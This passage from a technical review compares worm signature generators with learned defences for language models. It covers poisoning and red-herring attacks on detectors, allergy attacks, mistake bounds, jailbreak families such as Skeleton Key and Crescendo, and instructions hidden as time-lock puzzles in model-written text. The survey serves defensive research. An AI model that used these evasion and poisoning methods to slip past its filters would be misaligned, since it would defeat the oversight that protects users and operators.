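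Kong and colleagues compared Polygraph, Hamsa and SAS on 400 worm samples made with Clet, the disguising tool used in the earlier Hamsa tests. All three had similar accuracy when the pool contained only worms. When the researchers added 400 decoys based on Perdisci and colleagues' method, Polygraph's and Hamsa's signatures missed more than 20% of attacks, while SAS's error rates did not change.

In a separate test, SAS missed 0.42% of Clet attacks and flagged 0.072% of harmless web messages. Although SAS resisted decoys, only about 12% of its flags would be correct if one message in 10,000 were an attack, because harmless messages would far outnumber attacks.

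Kong and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could still evade SAS by disguising the program enough that their analysis could not read it, for instance with a second layer of encryption. Some attack programs also lack the four activities. The method depends on the attack containing machine code, which prompt injections lack. A comparable filter for text would need some other way to separate the words that influence a model from the words around them.

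### Misleading samples with correct labels

Even with perfect labelling, an attacker can mislead the signature generator, because the attacker also controls the content of genuine attacks. Newsome and colleagues studied worms that carry "red herrings", which are pieces of content the worm does not need. If a red herring recurs in the suspicious pool, the generator includes it in the signature. The signature then misses later copies of the worm that leave it out.

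Newsome and colleagues analyzed two versions of this attack. In one, the unnecessary content varied at random from copy to copy. In the other, every copy at first contained all of it, and the attacker dropped another piece whenever the generator issued a new signature. Dropping pieces was more effective but harder to carry out, because the attacker had to find out when the signature changed. They also implemented the random version with a real exploit for a web server, and the share of worm copies that Polygraph missed matched their calculations.

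They then modeled how far such a worm could spread among a million vulnerable machines. The worm tried internet addresses at random, and the generator monitored 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses, so it would collect one sample for about every 4.3 million attempts. About one address in 4,300 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so the worm would infect roughly 1,000 machines per sample in the early stages.

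In the model, the generator was assumed to need five samples of an ordinary polymorphic worm. By the time it had them, the worm had infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. When the attacker dropped red herrings one at a time, the generator needed 400 samples, which gave the worm time to reach 330,000 machines, or 33%. With the random version of the attack, the worm reached up to 30.5% of machines.

These figures come from a model that favoured the defender by assuming that the labeller made no mistakes and that every new signature reached all machines instantly. If distributing a signature took time, the worm could spread further before the attacker had to drop the next piece. However, the 33% figure also assumed that the attacker noticed every update immediately, which favoured the attacker.

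Polygraph's clustering offered no protection. If it put all the worm samples in one cluster, the signature was the same as without clustering. If it split them up, each cluster's signature required more unnecessary content, and together the signatures caught no more of the worm than a single signature would have.

Red herrings did not work against Bayes signatures, because extra content that never appears in the innocuous pool leaves the threshold unchanged and only makes the worm easier to flag. But Newsome and colleagues found that if genuine attacks include content that also appears in a small share of legitimate requests, some of those requests can score higher than the worm. The operator must then block those legitimate requests or miss every attack, and collecting more samples does not help. Perdisci and colleagues' decoys created the same dilemma, but Newsome and colleagues' attack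 worked without any mislabelled samples. Newsome and colleagues expected their attack to work against Bayesian spam filters too, although they did not test one.

The innocuous pool was vulnerable too. Polygraph's designers had suggested using traffic recorded before the attacker could have known about the flaw, so that it could not contain the worm. In their later analysis, they pointed out that a patient attacker could plant misleading content in ordinary traffic before finding any flaw to exploit, so even an old recording could contain that content.

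### Generators designed to resist manipulation

Hamsa was much less susceptible to red herrings. It stops adding tokens to a signature once the signature causes few enough false positives, so it includes fewer unnecessary tokens. In one test of the random version, a Hamsa signature based on 100 samples missed 5% of worm copies, while Polygraph missed 70%.

Li and colleagues had proved a limit on the attacks Hamsa could miss, but Newsome and colleagues pointed out that it applies only to the worm samples already in the suspicious pool. If a worm changes after the generator has collected its samples, Hamsa can miss more attacks than the limit allows. Newsome and colleagues also argued that an attacker who could add noise to the pool could force Hamsa to replace its signature repeatedly.

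Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues (2008), in *LISABETH*, reported another attack on Hamsa that used misleading samples in the suspicious pool. They blamed Hamsa's practice of committing to one token at a time without considering the alternatives. Their own generator, Lisabeth, searches for every combination of tokens that covers enough of the suspicious pool and has an acceptable false positive rate on harmless traffic. It stops adding tokens to a combination once that rate is low enough. A misleading combination may still produce a signature, but it does not prevent Lisabeth from finding the correct one.

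They also proposed limiting the number of samples from any one network address, so that an attacker could not fill the pool from a single machine and would have to coordinate many. Cavallaro and colleagues described Lisabeth as resilient to every attack that poisons the suspicious pool, provided all copies of the worm contain the invariant bytes. This condition matters because some attacks have no invariant bytes that distinguish them from harmless traffic.

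### Rules that block legitimate traffic

In an allergy attack, the attacker deliberately causes false positives by inducing a generator to write signatures that match normal traffic, so that the filter blocks legitimate users. Chung and Mok (2006) introduced the term in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* and demonstrated the attack on Autograph. A missed attack leaves the network about as exposed as it would be without a generator, but an allergy attack leaves it worse off until someone removes the bad signatures.

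Autograph was vulnerable because it labels traffic by sender, so even an ordinary request from a suspicious machine enters the suspicious pool. Chung and Mok recorded traffic from two machines they controlled and ran Autograph on the recordings. They targeted requests for three pages on their university department's website.

To make the test harder, they first put all the content of these requests, along with requests for five related pages, on Autograph's list of strings that should never become signatures. The attack still worked because Autograph cut fragments of the requests into new blocks that were not on the list and turned them into signatures. In every setting where the fragments were long enough to produce a signature, at least eight of ten attempts succeeded.

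This demonstration had limits. Most of the signatures blocked requests from only one web browser, because requests differ slightly between browsers. The recordings also contained no suspicious traffic from other sources. On a real network, such traffic could have made the attacker's samples a smaller share of the pool, though Chung and Mok thought an attacker could easily overcome that with more machines.

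Chung and Mok also analyzed the designs of eight other generators without running them. A labeller that watches the host makes an allergy attack harder, since the attacker needs a real exploit to get a sample into the suspicious pool. The attack may still be possible, because a genuine attack can contain parts the attacker chooses freely. If the generator builds its signature from such a part, the signature may block harmless requests that contain the same bytes. Chung and Mok found this problem even in a signature method proposed for TaintCheck, whose labelling they considered free of false positives.

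They thought the underlying weakness was that most generators ignore what each part of an attack does. They identified one exception, Vigilante, which replays an attack and works out the conditions that allowed it to take control of the program. Its rules contain only those conditions, so unrelated content cannot enter them. They reached this conclusion by reading Vigilante's design and did not test it with an attack.

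A simpler precaution is to check each new signature against a recording of normal traffic, as Polygraph and Hamsa do. This catches many bad signatures, but a recording cannot include future traffic. Many websites give new pages predictable addresses, so an attacker may be able to target a page before it is published. A signature that blocks that page would produce no false positives when checked. Chung and Mok (2007) later argued that the problem is more fundamental, and presented two more allergy attacks that such checks cannot stop when normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

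A person could review each signature before deployment, but this would bring back the delay that automatic generation was supposed to remove. Chung and Mok also expected administrators to turn off a generator that required their approval for every signature.

### Attacks without the expected features

Some attacks defeat these generators without misleading them. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, identified flaws that an attacker exploits by leaving something out. Their example was libpng, a widely used library for reading PNG images. Certain PNG files must include a color palette. If the palette was missing, older versions of libpng could skip a length check on other data, which let an attacker take control of the program.

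The signatures of Polygraph and Hamsa cannot require that a string be absent. To test how much this mattered, Van Gundy and colleagues created working exploits for the flaw and gave the generators between 5 and 200 samples at a time, with no noise. For harmless traffic, they used downloads of more than 147,000 ordinary PNG images.

The median conjunction, ordered and Hamsa signatures missed every attack. The best of them missed 82.7% of attacks, and the best Bayes signature missed 63%. Many of the signatures relied on accidental details, including the date and time in the web server's replies. A signature that relied on the time could work for ten minutes at most, because later attacks carried a different time.

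The missing palette was only one cause. One version of the exploit always contained the same two address bytes that had distinguished the Apache worm from ordinary web requests. In this experiment, those bytes were nearly useless as a signature because they occurred by chance in about 63% of the harmless image downloads. How well an invariant string works as a signature therefore depends on the surrounding traffic as well as on the attack.

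Van Gundy and colleagues suggested that a generator with knowledge of the file format might do better. They discussed ShieldGen, which another group had developed at the same time. ShieldGen alters a captured attack and checks which versions still work, so it can discard details such as the time. Van Gundy's group thought it might produce an accurate rule for the libpng flaw, but doubted that it could handle omitted features in general, because it does not try every combination of changes.

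Scripting languages cause a different problem. The worms in the Polygraph and Hamsa tests took over a program by corrupting its memory, which usually required part of a fixed address. In *Catch Me, If You Can*, Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna built a test worm in PHP, a language used to program websites. It exploited a flaw that let an attacker run PHP code directly, so it needed no memory address. PHP also offers many ways to write the same instructions, so the worm could change its form more freely.

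The researchers trained Polygraph and Hamsa on pools that contained only copies of this worm, then tested the signatures on 15,049 new copies. With clustering, Polygraph's conjunction signatures missed 15.93% of them and its ordered signatures missed 18.18%. Without clustering, they missed none but blocked about half of the harmless test requests, because they matched any request for a common type of page. One representative Hamsa signature missed 91.84%. It consisted mainly of short strings that happened to recur in the encrypted part of the samples.

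The PHP worm therefore defeated Hamsa but only weakened Polygraph, which still caught more than four out of five copies with clustering. The researchers had shortened Polygraph's samples to keep the running time manageable, which helped its results. Even so, the experiment showed that a generator can perform much worse when an attack has more ways to express the same instructions.

### Evidence on language model safeguards

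None of these experiments involved a language model, and there is little direct evidence on poisoning rule learners used against prompt injection. Liu, Jacob and colleagues, and Shire and Kim measured the errors of finished detectors but did not test the effects of tampering with their training data, so their results do not show how many more false positives an attacker could cause.

The percentages from the worm experiments cannot be used to estimate how vulnerable a detector built on a language model would be. The effect of 50% deliberate noise on Polygraph, for instance, depended on how Polygraph merges samples and weights tokens. A detector built on a language model learns differently and could be more or less vulnerable. Testing this would require training the same detector on clean and manipulated samples, then comparing both its missed attacks and its false positives.

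Newsome and colleagues suggested, among other defenses, training on malicious samples that did not come from the attacker. OpenAI does this when it strengthens its monitoring, because its own models produce the injections. Outsiders have little control over these samples, but it is still unclear whether rules learned from them also catch the injections that real attackers write.

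## Mathematical limits on learning signatures from an adversary

The attacks of 2006 and 2007 each exploited particular generators, so a better design might have resisted them. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song asked what any generator could achieve when an attacker shapes its samples. They adapted results from learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from examples, and proved that an attacker can force every generator of this kind to make a certain number of mistakes.

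### Counting mistakes

Their framework treats signature generation as a series of predictions. The learner receives a request, predicts whether it is an attack, and then receives the correct answer, which it can use to revise its rule. The attacker chooses the requests and their order. This is the mistake-bound model, which Littlestone analyzed in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). The model's measure of a learner is the largest number of mistakes an attacker could force, however long the sequence.

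In the theorems from the slides for Venkataraman and colleagues' conference talk, the true signature is a conjunction of *n* tokens, called critical tokens. The attacker hides each critical token in a group of *r* tokens that the generator cannot yet tell apart. The true signature could be any combination of one token from each group, so there are *r*ⁿ possibilities.

The size of these groups depends partly on the generator. A generator that uses only how often each token occurs in normal traffic will confuse more tokens than one that also uses how often pairs occur. Venkataraman and colleagues argued that attackers could build such groups against the generators of the time, and Newsome and colleagues' red herrings are an example. The tokens in a group don't need identical statistics, as long as they keep the generator from finding the true signature.

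If there are four critical tokens and each group has 16 members, the generator has 64 candidate tokens and 16⁴ = 65,536 possible signatures.

### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

The first theorem is that an attacker can force any deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) to make at least *n* log *r* mistakes. In the example, using base-2 logarithms, that is 4 × 4 = 16 mistakes.

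To see why, suppose a request contains every token from three of the groups and half the tokens from the fourth. It is an attack only if the fourth group's critical token is in that half. The learner has no evidence about which half contains it, so whatever it predicts, some possible signature makes the prediction wrong. The next three requests split the remaining eight tokens, then four, then two. The learner makes four mistakes on this group and 16 across all four. Because the learner is deterministic, one can work out all its predictions in advance and find a single signature that makes every one of them wrong.

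A learner that makes random choices is harder to predict but makes only somewhat fewer mistakes. If the critical token is equally likely to be in either half, any guess is wrong half the time. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least ½*n* log *r*, or 8 in the example.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 16 mistakes, and Littlestone's *halving algorithm* never makes more. It keeps a list of all the signatures that fit the answers so far and predicts whatever the majority of them would. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list, so 65,536 signatures are reduced to one after at most 16 mistakes. But ten groups of 1,000 tokens would produce 10³⁰ signatures, far too many to store.

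Littlestone's *Winnow* algorithm avoids the list by keeping one weight for each token. He presented it for rules satisfied by any one of several features, but a small change adapts it to conjunctions. In the example, all 64 weights start at 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the tokens missing from a request and lets the request through if the total exceeds 32. If the request turns out to be an attack, none of the missing tokens can be critical, so Winnow sets their weights to zero. If Winnow blocks a harmless request, at least one missing token must be critical, so it doubles the weights of all the missing tokens.

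Littlestone proved that this version of Winnow makes at most 2*n* log₂ *N* + 2 mistakes, where *N* is the total number of tokens. In the example, this limit is 50, about three times the minimum. Adding irrelevant tokens raises the limit slowly, so with 6,400 tokens instead of 64, it would be 103.

Each of those 16 or 50 mistakes can represent many successful attacks, because in practice a rule that misses one form of an attack will miss every copy of it until the next update. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. Littlestone noted that the attacker can repeat a familiar request as often as he likes before sending one that causes the next mistake.

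### Ruling out one kind of error

Operators often care much more about one kind of error than the other. The theorems show that an attacker can force a learner that must avoid one kind entirely to make many more errors of the other kind. The table gives the bounds for four critical tokens and shows how they change if the attacker doubles the group size.

| Requirement | Bound | *r* = 16 | *r* = 32 |
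|---|---|---|---|
| Either error allowed, deterministic learner | *n* log₂ *r* | 16 mistakes | 20 mistakes |
| Either error allowed, randomized learner | ½*n* log₂ *r* | 8 expected mistakes | 10 expected mistakes |
| No false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) | 60 missed attacks | 124 missed attacks |
| No false negatives | *r*ⁿ − 1 | 65,535 false positives | 1,048,575 false positives |

A learner that must never block a harmless request can block only requests that are certain to be attacks. At first, that means requests containing all 64 tokens. The attacker sends an attack that leaves out one unnecessary token, and the learner has to let it through because that token might have been critical. The learner can then ignore that token, but the attacker can repeat this with each of the 60 unnecessary tokens.

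A learner that may never miss an attack has to block every request that might be one. The attacker can send harmless requests that each contain one token from every group. Each request matches exactly one possible signature, so the learner has to block it, and finding out that it was harmless rules out only that signature. The attacker can force 65,535 of these false alarms before only the true signature is left. The learner gets much less information from a harmless sample than from an attack, because every attack must contain all the critical tokens.

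Allowing a single error of the forbidden kind can greatly reduce the bound. With one missed attack allowed, the bound on false positives falls from 65,535 to 255. With one false positive allowed, the bound on missed attacks falls from 60 to 45.

These are worst cases, and a detector may do much better against an attacker who isn't trying to exploit how it learns. Liu wasn't testing the theorems, but found a similar trade-off in finished prompt injection detectors. On one benchmark of agent tasks, some detectors that caught many injections at their default settings missed almost all of them when Liu limited false positives to 1%. One of them, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection on a different benchmark at the same limit, so how severe the trade-off was depended heavily on the data.

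### Attacks that have little in common with normal traffic

The forced mistakes above depend on harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, including some that contain all but one of the critical tokens. If such requests never occur in normal traffic, wrongly blocking them does no harm.

Venkataraman and colleagues therefore considered a learner that only has to classify attacks and common harmless requests correctly. They defined the *overlap ratio*, *d*, as the fraction of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If only five tokens of a ten-token signature ever appear together there, *d* is 0.5.

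For linear separators, which add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, the lower bound then becomes the logarithm of *r* to base 1/*d*. With groups of 16 tokens, the bound is two mistakes if *d* is 0.25, four if *d* is 0.5 and about ten if *d* is 0.75. For randomized learners, it is a quarter as large.

A weaker lower bound means only that this proof no longer rules out a learner succeeding after a few mistakes. Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that pattern extraction may work for exploits with very little overlap, provided the learner receives few or no mislabelled samples. Not every worm meets the first condition. The Apache exploit probably had a high overlap because it contained ordinary web keywords.

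### Why the mistakes eventually stop

All these bounds assume that every label is correct, so better labelling would not prevent the mistakes. A more complicated type of signature would not prevent them either, because the theorems allow the learner to use any rule.

The learner eventually finds the right signature, but only because that signature never changes. Each mistake rules out some of a finite number of possible signatures. Venkataraman and colleagues state in their slides that the learner would never converge if the attacker could change the target. Each new exploit with different critical tokens could force another 16 mistakes, with no limit on the total. For worms, a fixed target was a reasonable assumption as long as the attacker kept using the same software flaw.

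### Learning while a worm spreads

A mistake bound doesn't show how much damage a worm does while the generator is learning. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) models the worm's spread and the generator's learning together. In its model, infected machines send out attacks, the defender captures a fixed share of them as samples, and each sample improves the filter.

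They assumed that after *l* samples, the filter misses an attack with probability

(*A* / (*A* + *l*))^*α*.

The constant *A* sets how many samples the filter needs before its miss rate drops much, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly the rate falls after that. With *A* = 1,000 and *α* = 1, the filter misses half of all attacks after 1,000 samples and 10% after 9,000. With *α* = 2, those rates are 25% and 1%.

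Let *c* be the number of new infections per captured sample if there were no filter. With the filter, the next sample brings only *c* times the miss probability in new infections. The total number of infections is the sum of these amounts over all samples, plus the first infected machine. If *α* is greater than 1, the sum stays finite however many samples arrive, and the total is at most

1 + *cA* / (*α* − 1).

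If *α* is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit. Valizadeh and van Dijk concluded that a generator can contain a worm only if *α* is greater than 1.

The paper's example had 350,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, and the defender captured one attack attempt in 1,000. The worm chose addresses at random, so it needed about 12,300 attempts to find a vulnerable machine. The defender therefore captured about 12 samples for each infection. With *A* = 1,000, the formula limits the worm to 83 machines if *α* is 2 and 42 if *α* is 3. The worm's speed doesn't affect these limits, because a faster worm also gives the defender samples faster. An attacker would gain more by avoiding capture, since the limit for *α* = 2 would rise to about 816 if the defender captured a tenth as many attempts.

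The boundary at 1 is less abrupt in practice than it sounds. At exactly 1, the equations give about 1,100 infections, under 1% of the vulnerable machines, by the time the defender has collected a billion samples. At 0.5, the worm would have infected more than 100,000 machines. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, modeled only 10,000 steps, and over that period an exponent of 0.9 was enough to keep the attacker from infecting many machines.

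These small totals depend on assumptions that favour the defender, namely that every site shares its samples and that the generator produces and distributes each new signature instantly. With any delay, the worm's speed would matter again. The model also leaves out attackers who mislead the learner, because Valizadeh and van Dijk knew of no such attack outside research. Such an attacker could keep the miss probability high no matter how many samples the defender collected, as happened in Newsome and colleagues' model of red herrings. The formula for the miss probability is also an assumption, and Valizadeh and van Dijk left estimating it for a real generator to future work.

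### Learners that may abstain

The learners discussed so far had to classify every input. A filter could instead hold a doubtful document for a slower check, and recent theory examines how much this helps. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main model. Inputs arrive from a fixed source of clean data, but an attacker can insert any number of his own. The learner can predict or abstain, and it never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted. A wrong prediction always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. Since the learner trains on the same stream it classifies, the attacker can both poison its training and try to evade it.

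Abstaining helps most with rules that an attacker could otherwise exploit forever. Suppose the correct rule is to block every document whose score exceeds an unknown cutoff. The attacker can always choose a score between the highest known to be harmless and the lowest known to be malicious. If the learner has to guess, the attacker can make every guess wrong, and the gap never closes because scores can be arbitrarily close together.

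A learner that knows the distribution of clean data can avoid this problem. While a meaningful share of clean documents falls in the gap, the learner makes predictions, chosen so that every mistake greatly reduces the remaining uncertainty. Once clean documents hardly ever fall there, it abstains, because almost anything in the gap must then come from the attacker.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves the strongest guarantees so far. They depend on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. It is 1 for cutoffs and 16 for the 65,536 signatures in the earlier example. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it makes a number of mistakes over *T* inputs at most proportional to the VC dimension times log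 *T*, and on average it abstains on no more than two clean inputs. For a cutoff rule and a million inputs, the paper's formula allows at most 48 mistakes.

Not knowing the clean distribution makes the problem much harder. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that even with a VC dimension of 1, an attacker can force a number of errors proportional to √*T*. The attacker divides the stream into about √*T* blocks that could each plausibly be the clean data, though only one is. If the learner abstains, the input has about a 1/√*T* chance of being clean. If it predicts, it has a similar chance of being wrong, and a mistake in one block reveals nothing useful about the next. Over *T* inputs, the errors add up to about √*T* whether the learner abstains or predicts.

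For a million inputs, √*T* is 1,000, or 0.1% of the stream, before constant factors. The learner can make fewer mistakes if it abstains on more clean inputs, or abstain on fewer if it accepts more mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues determined exactly how this trade-off scales with *T* and the VC dimension when the attacker fixes all the inputs in advance. Essentially the same guarantee holds if the learner never learns the correct label after abstaining. This matters for a filter that discards doubtful documents, because nobody may check whether they were attacks.

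The guarantees are weaker when the attacker can react to the learner's decisions. For linear classifiers with *p* features, Blanchard and colleagues' bound on errors includes a term proportional to *p*⁵. With 100 features, that term alone is 10 billion, so the bound is not useful for a stream of a million documents. A detector that uses a language model's internal activity may have thousands of features.

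The main results also assume correct labels and a fixed target, as the 2008 theorems did. Heinzler relaxed the assumption of correct labels in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), but only for simple cutoffs with a known clean distribution and labels that are wrong at random. An attacker who causes mislabelling, as in the decoy experiments, would choose which labels are wrong.

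### Impossibility results for prompt filters

Other researchers have studied whether any filter, however it was built, could stop all malicious prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Signatures are filters of this kind, since they are meant to use little compute.

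The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. When a language model writes text, it chooses words partly at random. An attacker can replace those random choices with an encoded puzzle that contains an instruction, and the result still reads like ordinary text. A model with enough computing time can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

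The theorem shows that no fast filter is good enough for some models, but not that any existing model would solve a hidden puzzle and obey it. Ball and colleagues acknowledged that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argued that flaws which seemed artificial have later led to serious attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. Their broader conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe, goes beyond what the theorem proves about the models people use today.

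*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers that rewrite dangerous prompts and leave safe ones unchanged. It proves that if small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the wrapper's output, some prompts on the boundary between safe and dangerous must pass through unaltered. The theorem does not cover filters that block prompts, so it bears less directly on signatures.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) examines whether a model can recover the source of a text from its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text can produce the same representations, even the best method of telling them apart will sometimes be wrong, so the model alone cannot guarantee that it will prevent every attack. A filter outside the model has an advantage because the surrounding software can usually identify which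 text came from a tool or an email. The result sets no minimum number of successful attacks, and Pant and colleagues stressed that some defences may still work much better than others.

### Which assumptions hold for language

The lower bounds from 2008 require fewer assumptions about language than the methods that nearly achieve them. Venkataraman and colleagues noted that their bounds for conjunctions also apply to more complex rules. Attackers could plausibly add phrases to prompt injections that a learner would mistake for essential ones. But the theorems do not establish how large such groups of phrases could be for a detector built on a language model, so there is no basis for estimating how many mistakes the detector would make.

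The limits on mistakes for the halving algorithm and Winnow hold only if the algorithm can represent the true rule. If a model will follow the same instruction in countless different wordings, no conjunction of words is the true signature, and neither limit applies. A richer type of rule might describe the attacks correctly, but its limit would probably be higher. The overlap ratio has not been shown to be low for prompt injections either. An injected request to forward a file can use the same words as a colleague's genuine request.

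The race model applies only partly to prompt injection. Its calculation works even if attacks don't copy themselves, but it requires the defender to capture a steady share of them and learn something from each one that helps with the next. That may be realistic for a mass campaign, but not for a one-off injection.

Correct labels are harder to define for prompt injections than for worms. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes an input that contains an injected instruction from an attack that succeeds because the model follows it. A labeller that records only successes would mark the same email as an attack on one model and harmless on another, and the label could change when the developer updates the model. Labelling every embedded instruction as an attack would avoid this, but it would also mislabel instructions an agent is supposed to follow.

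Sometimes the text alone does not determine whether it is an attack. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the claim is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. They argued informally that any fixed policy must therefore either block some legitimate requests or allow some attacks.

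They also tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a widely available detector, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The low scores are not surprising, because the emails contained none of the wording such detectors look for. A detector trained on these emails might learn to recognize the clause, but it still could not tell whether the department head had approved the refund without access to the approval records or to someone who could check.

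## Experiments that build language model defences from observed attacks

Worm signatures worked because every attack had to contain certain bytes to exploit the vulnerable program. Since 2024, several groups have tested how well the same method of building defences from observed attacks works on attacks in ordinary language, which may have no wording in common. Some of their systems still write text patterns. Others write rules in plain English for a second model to apply, or retrain a model on the attacks.

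### Learning from a single jailbreak

The earliest of these experiments concerned jailbreaks, not prompt injection. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rapid Response* that people had broken some of the best new jailbreak defences within hours of release. The paper suggested that developers instead watch for successful jailbreaks and block each new type after seeing a few examples.

The experiment used three language models, each behind an input guard, a separate model that reads every prompt first and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. The attacks came from six known families, each with a version the defence could learn from and an altered version that appeared only in the final test.

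| Family | Idea | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target complies | Adds translated and misspelled words |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside another task, such as completing a table | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds a further instruction about the reply |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
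| Crescendo | The conversation leads up to the request gradually | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | The request is in code | Uses a different code |

In the hardest setting, the defence had only one successful example from each attack family. To produce more, a language model summarized the technique in the example, then applied it to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 such attempts per family. The defender could therefore generate extra samples, whereas Polygraph had to wait for a worm to send more copies. Many of the generated samples failed to reproduce the original technique.

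Five methods then learned from the examples and variations. The one closest to a worm signature used a language model to write regular expressions, which are patterns that a program can quickly match against text. The model wrote a pattern for each sample, and a program checked that it matched the jailbreak and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If the pattern failed, the model received the error and tried again, up to five times. The filter blocked any prompt that matched a surviving pattern.

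Another method fine-tuned the input guard by continuing its training on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts. Of the other three methods, one trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts, one showed the guard the known jailbreaks most similar to the prompt before each decision, and one added a reminder to the end of the user's prompt.

After one example per family, fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average, a factor of more than 240. For altered attacks the reduction was 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. The regular expressions also cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on altered ones. (Peng and colleagues show the size of this loss in a chart and do not state a figure.)

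One would expect a loss like this if jailbreaks have few strings in common. A pattern that matches a request inside a table may not match the same request inside a paragraph. A fine-tuned guard can respond to looser similarities between the two prompts.

The variations accounted for much of the defences' success. Fine-tuning without them left an average attack success rate of 12% across familiar and altered attacks, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts per family. The variations helped the regular expressions less, reducing the attack success rate by roughly half. Using a more capable model to write the variations helped fine-tuning but made little difference to the other methods.

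All five methods blocked more harmless prompts than the original guard. Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for fine-tuning. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the fine-tuned guard may have partly learned to recognize prompts from that collection.

The filter could contain about 6,000 regular expressions, so their false matches could also add up. If each one wrongly matched one harmless prompt in a million, together they could block up to 0.6% of harmless prompts, six times the limit that Jacob and colleagues set for their detector.

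The experiment also assumed that the developer could reliably identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which gave the learner correct labels. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew the method might design attacks to exploit it. They added that responding after the first success may not be enough when a single harmful output can do serious damage. This is a particular problem for agents, because one successful injection may be enough to transfer money.

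### Systems that write a new rule after a miss

Several 2026 systems use a similar cycle to keep a defence up to date. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most like a worm signature generator. It borrows a technique from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, in which each input that breaks the current program becomes a test for the next version.

CAITLYN starts with a library of 24 detection rules. Some are scripts that search for text patterns without using a language model, and others are short prompts that get a one-line verdict from one. When an attack gets past these rules, a language model drafts a new one. A separate program tests the draft on stored attacks and harmless data. If the draft misses too many attacks or blocks too much harmless data, the model revises it. A rule that passes goes into the library with a record of where it came from.

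Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN on injection techniques that its starting library did not cover. The original rules left agents vulnerable, and the new ones substantially lowered the attack success rate in three agent environments. CAITLYN checks drafts against stored harmless data, much as Polygraph and Hamsa check against normal traffic, and none of these checks can cover material that does not exist yet.

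In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe HARD, a system whose samples are complete records of runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent failed to complete its legitimate task. A language model identifies which part of the defence was responsible, such as the part that controls what the agent reads or the part that checks its actions. Another model then edits that part, changing as little as possible. Because failed legitimate tasks count as errors, HARD learns from false positives as well as missed attacks. Newsome and colleagues had hoped operators would give a signature generator this kind of feedback.

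Indirect injections succeeded against HARD 1.0% of the time and direct injections 15.4% of the time, in tests using attacks it had not learned from. Attack success rates against three hand-written defences ranged from 13% to 66% across four types of attack, including poisoned memories and poisoned add-on tools. HARD scored between 91.9% and 95.0% on ordinary tasks. The test attacks came largely from the same benchmark as the training attacks, so they may have resembled the training attacks more closely than an entirely new attack would.

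Neither result shows how long an update takes in practice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) gives an approximate figure for a production guardrail against jailbreaks and harmful content. The system monitors live traffic and retrains a small model after it confirms a failure, which takes hours instead of the usual weeks. That may be fast enough to keep up with an attacker who changes the wording every week, but not every hour.

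The same work identifies a problem with repeated retraining. On an unfamiliar threat, the current model tends to err in one direction, either blocking too much or missing too much. The system adjusts the mix of new training samples to correct this.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) stores written rules in a shared memory. After the system detects unsafe output, a language model adds a new rule. When two rules conflict, the rule for refusing a request takes priority. This is cautious, but a single bad rule could block legitimate requests, much as an allergy attack did with worm filters.

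### Written rules for a second model

A fine-tuned guard gives no reasons for its decisions, which makes its mistakes hard to diagnose. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model apply an explicit list of rules and explain its verdict.

AgentWatcher first reduces the amount of text to judge, because an agent may read a lot during one task and detectors become less reliable as their input gets longer. When the agent proposes an action, such as sending a payment, AgentWatcher looks for the passages that led to it using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that indicate how much one token influences the model's processing of another.

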